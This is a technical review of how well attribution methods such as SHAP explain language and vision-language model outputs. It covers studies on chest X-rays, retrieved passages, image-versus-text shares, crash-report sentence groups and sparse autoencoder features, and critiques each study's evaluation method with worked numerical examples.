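Xiong, Jin and Sinha (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, judge attribution methods only on cases where the model's prediction depended on the region of the X-ray that experts had marked as relevant. They find these cases by counterfactual editing, which alters the region and checks the effect on the prediction. They select cases this way because a model can answer a question without using the marked region, and a heatmap that ignores the region would then be correct.

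The MedFocus study compared 11 attribution methods on six openly available models, with both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. The existing methods often failed to identify the evidence the models used, and the study's own method, MedFocus, did substantially better. This finding is about the methods as a group and is not evidence about SHAP in particular.

The filter removes the doubt about whether the model used the marked region. But because high attribution on that region is correct in every case that passes, a method that highlighted medically conspicuous areas whether or not the model used them could still score well, as in the watermark experiments without a control network. The rejected cases could serve as a control, since a good method should give the marked region less attribution when editing it has no effect. The filter probably also rejects some cases with redundant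 evidence, for example when a disease is visible in both lungs and the experts marked only one.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage that supports an answer can have almost no effect if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that the command `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. A model that learned this in training may give the same answer without the passage.

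Trinh and colleagues count a low score for such a passage as a failure of the attribution method. That seems too harsh if the score is meant to measure how much this output depends on the passage, because the output barely depends on it. But the low score would mislead someone who deletes the passage as irrelevant and later needs it to verify the answer. Removing the passage from the prompt cannot show whether it supports the answer, because that depends on the content of the two texts.

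Running the model without any passages shows whether prior knowledge is a likely explanation. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.94 without passages and 0.96 with two, each of which adds 0.01. Each passage then has a 50% share of a gain of only 0.02. On an unfamiliar question, a 50% share could be of a gain of 0.70, from 0.25 to 0.95.

Trinh and colleagues include this baseline in a test on their multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. They measure accuracy with no passages, with all of them, with the top-ranked ones removed, and with only the top-ranked ones. They then express the results as fractions of the gain in accuracy from the full context. These are the results for the language model Qwen3-32B:

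| Method | Passages tested | Gain recovered when kept alone | Gain lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenShapley | Top 1 | 62% | 5% |
| TokenShapley | Top 3 | 84% | 24% |
| AttriBoT | Top 1 | 56% | 7% |
| AttriBoT | Top 3 | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | Top 1 | 86% | 25% |
| TracLLM | Top 3 | 100% | 44% |

None of these three methods is SHAP, though TokenShapley is related to it. With each method, the top passages are far more sufficient than necessary. Redundancy is a likely reason, because the researchers chose all six passages in each context for relevance to the same question and answer. Testing only by removal would have made the top passages look unimportant.

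The results for the smaller LLaMA3-8B are probably noisy. For three of the four methods tested, every figure is a rounded multiple of one eighth, which suggests that each is a share of very few correct answers added by the full context. TokenShapley recovered less of the gain when three passages were kept (30%) than when two were kept (59%).

The study also compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning on documents that contained half of them. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means they are identical. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average roughly 0.32, so the lowest agreement is close to chance. Attribution scores based on the probability of the response also fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's, which come from the model's internal states, changed only slightly. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning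 on unrelated documents would show how much of the change in rankings comes from the new knowledge.

Trinh and colleagues also warn that removal-based tests favour removal-based methods. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, they removed the segment that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. With Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT scored 92 and TokenShapley 3.5. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one segment at a time, so the test largely measures how well AttriBoT estimates its own target. The score for the cybersecurity questions uses accuracy and combines necessity and sufficiency. On those questions, with the same model and the top three passages tested, TokenShapley did better than AttriBoT (0.53 against 0.42). SHAP also averages the effects of removing parts of the input, so a removal test of SHAP is not fully independent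 either.

### Rescaling image and text scores by masking

The split between image and text can also come directly from removal tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in VTRACE, a method for vision-language models that reason step by step. VTRACE's token scores come from the model's attention calculations and are not SHAP values. They include indirect effects, where an image patch influences a word in the reasoning that in turn influences the answer.

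Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods ranked answer letters and punctuation above the image patches that mattered. They correct for this by replacing the image $I$, the text $T$, or both with padding tokens, which carry no content. If $D$ is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the model's original response, the two-player Shapley formula from the previous section becomes

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\left(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T\right),\qquad \phi_T=\tfrac12\left(D_T+D_{IT}-D_I\right)$$

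$D_I$ is the loss from removing the image, and $D_{IT}-D_T$ is the amount recovered by keeping the image when the text is removed. The image's value, before dividing by the total, is the average of these two quantities.

Suppose the falls are 4 for the image, 6 for the text and 9 for both. The image then gets 3.5 and the text 5.5, so the image's share is 39%. If the raw token scores add up to 1 for the image and 9 for the text, multiplying every image score by about 5.7 raises the image's share from 10% to 39% without changing the order of the patches. VTRACE skips this step if either modality's value is zero or negative, because the split would not be a sensible percentage.

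In an experiment that left out one component of VTRACE at a time, the rescaling made only a small difference. When the researchers restored image and text tokens in order of their scores, the area under the recovery curve was 0.610 with rescaling and 0.602 without it. When they removed tokens in that order, the area was 0.187 with rescaling and 0.200 without it (lower is better). Leaving out the indirect effects mattered much more, cutting the recovery area to 0.470. VTRACE also beat seven other methods, none of which was SHAP, on six sets of visual reasoning questions.

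One could apply the same rescaling to SHAP attribution masses, although Yuan and colleagues did not test this. It would stop the number of patches from affecting the split in MM-SHAP, but it would not make the patch values more accurate.

A limitation is that masking the image leaves the model's written reasoning in place. If the response says that there are two dogs and then answers "two", the answer is still easy to predict from the earlier sentence without the image. The image gets credit mainly for the sentence that first mentions the dogs, so its share for the whole response can differ considerably from its share for the answer.

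#### Comparing attribution mass with the loss of output

MAS, one of the study's evaluation measures, tests attribution shares almost directly. As tokens are removed, it compares the fraction of attribution mass that remains, $m_k$, with the fraction of the output that remains, $r_k$, and penalises the gap $|r_k-m_k|$. If the removed tokens had 40% of the mass but removing them reduced the output by 70%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

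Even exact Shapley values can do badly on this measure. In the first section's example of the car, road and tree, removing the car leaves 42% of the mass but none of the output, a gap of 42 points. MAS therefore tests whether shares predict the effect of removing tokens in one particular order, which is useful to know, but Shapley values don't guarantee it.

### Giving each sentence a single value

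An analyst can compute sentence shares without summing token-level SHAP values by leaving out whole sentences when computing the Shapley values. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, for language models they fine-tuned on 58,903 crash reports from Washington State and Illinois to predict outcomes such as crash severity. They use sampling to estimate these grouped Shapley values.

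Zhao and colleagues split each report at full stops and commas, and GPT-4o sorted the pieces into 14 labelled groups for Washington and 12 for Illinois, such as driver behaviour or blood alcohol. Each group is one player, and its pieces are either all present or all absent. The values keep their signs. For a Washington crash that caused serious injuries, driver behaviour contributed 0.258 to the predicted probability, information about the people involved 0.149, and the daylight and dry road −0.009. A long group does not get a larger value just because it has more tokens to add up, and positive and negative effects within a group offset each other before any absolute values are taken.

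By the paper's formula, the contributions sum to the model's confidence minus the probability it gives when it receives only the task instructions, although the paper states that they sum to the confidence itself. If that probability is 0.2 and the full report raises it to 0.9, the contributions add up to 0.7. An analyst needs the baseline probability to interpret the contributions.

A removal test would be useful because the model appears to respond to combinations of facts. In predictions of severe crashes, the work-zone group contributed an average of 0.03 when the driver was sober and 0.22 when the driver had been drinking. If part of the predicted probability depends on having both facts, deleting either one removes all of that part, while the Shapley value gives each fact only half. These figures describe the model's predictions, not how much alcohol or work zones contribute to real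 crashes.

Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text, whereas Zhao and colleagues warn that masking individual tokens can make a prompt ambiguous. But a report with only two or three groups is still unlike the complete reports used in fine-tuning. In a separate calculation for the four main parts of each report, Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining the model on different combinations of parts and measuring its performance. For severity in Washington, information about the vehicles and people contributed 0.314, and information about the vehicles' movements 0.110. Retraining shows how useful a part is to a model that has learned to work without the others, which can differ from how much the original model relies on it, as the earlier simulation with two nearly identical groups of features illustrated.

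### Intervening on features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, test SHAP itself, but on a language model's internal features instead of parts of its input. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Theirs has 32,768 features and is applied to one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model released in 2019.

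The researchers trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers' outputs. They then changed features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word shifted. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the average SHAP value and the size of this shift was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the small neural network. For the direction of the shift, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant.

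The result for direction says little about SHAP, because of how the study averages the values. For a linear classifier with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average signed SHAP value is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\left(\bar x_j-\mu_j\right)$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean in the evaluated sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean in the reference sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same data, so the difference between the means is mostly sampling error, and its sign is close to random. The plain weight $w_j$, which does not have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the shift. Averaging absolute SHAP values, as attribution shares do, would avoid the cancellation but would also discard the direction.

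SHAP values for individual sentences did better on direction than the averaged ones, but their correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features. The results are also weak because the SHAP values explain the classifiers, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this approach to find out whether the features matter to the language model. But a feature can help a classifier detect sentiment even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose between those two words. To check an attribution share, the analyst should measure the same output that the SHAP values explain.

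Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation may be that most of the features the word had activated are at zero once it is gone, leaving little for SHAP to attribute in the edited sentence. Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with watermarks.

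The study's three attribution methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method) agreed much more with one another than with the interventions. For the neural network, the correlations between them were 0.42 to 0.80. All three explain the same classifier using the same reference data, so they can share errors. When two such methods both give a region a high share, the second result adds much less evidence than masking the region would.
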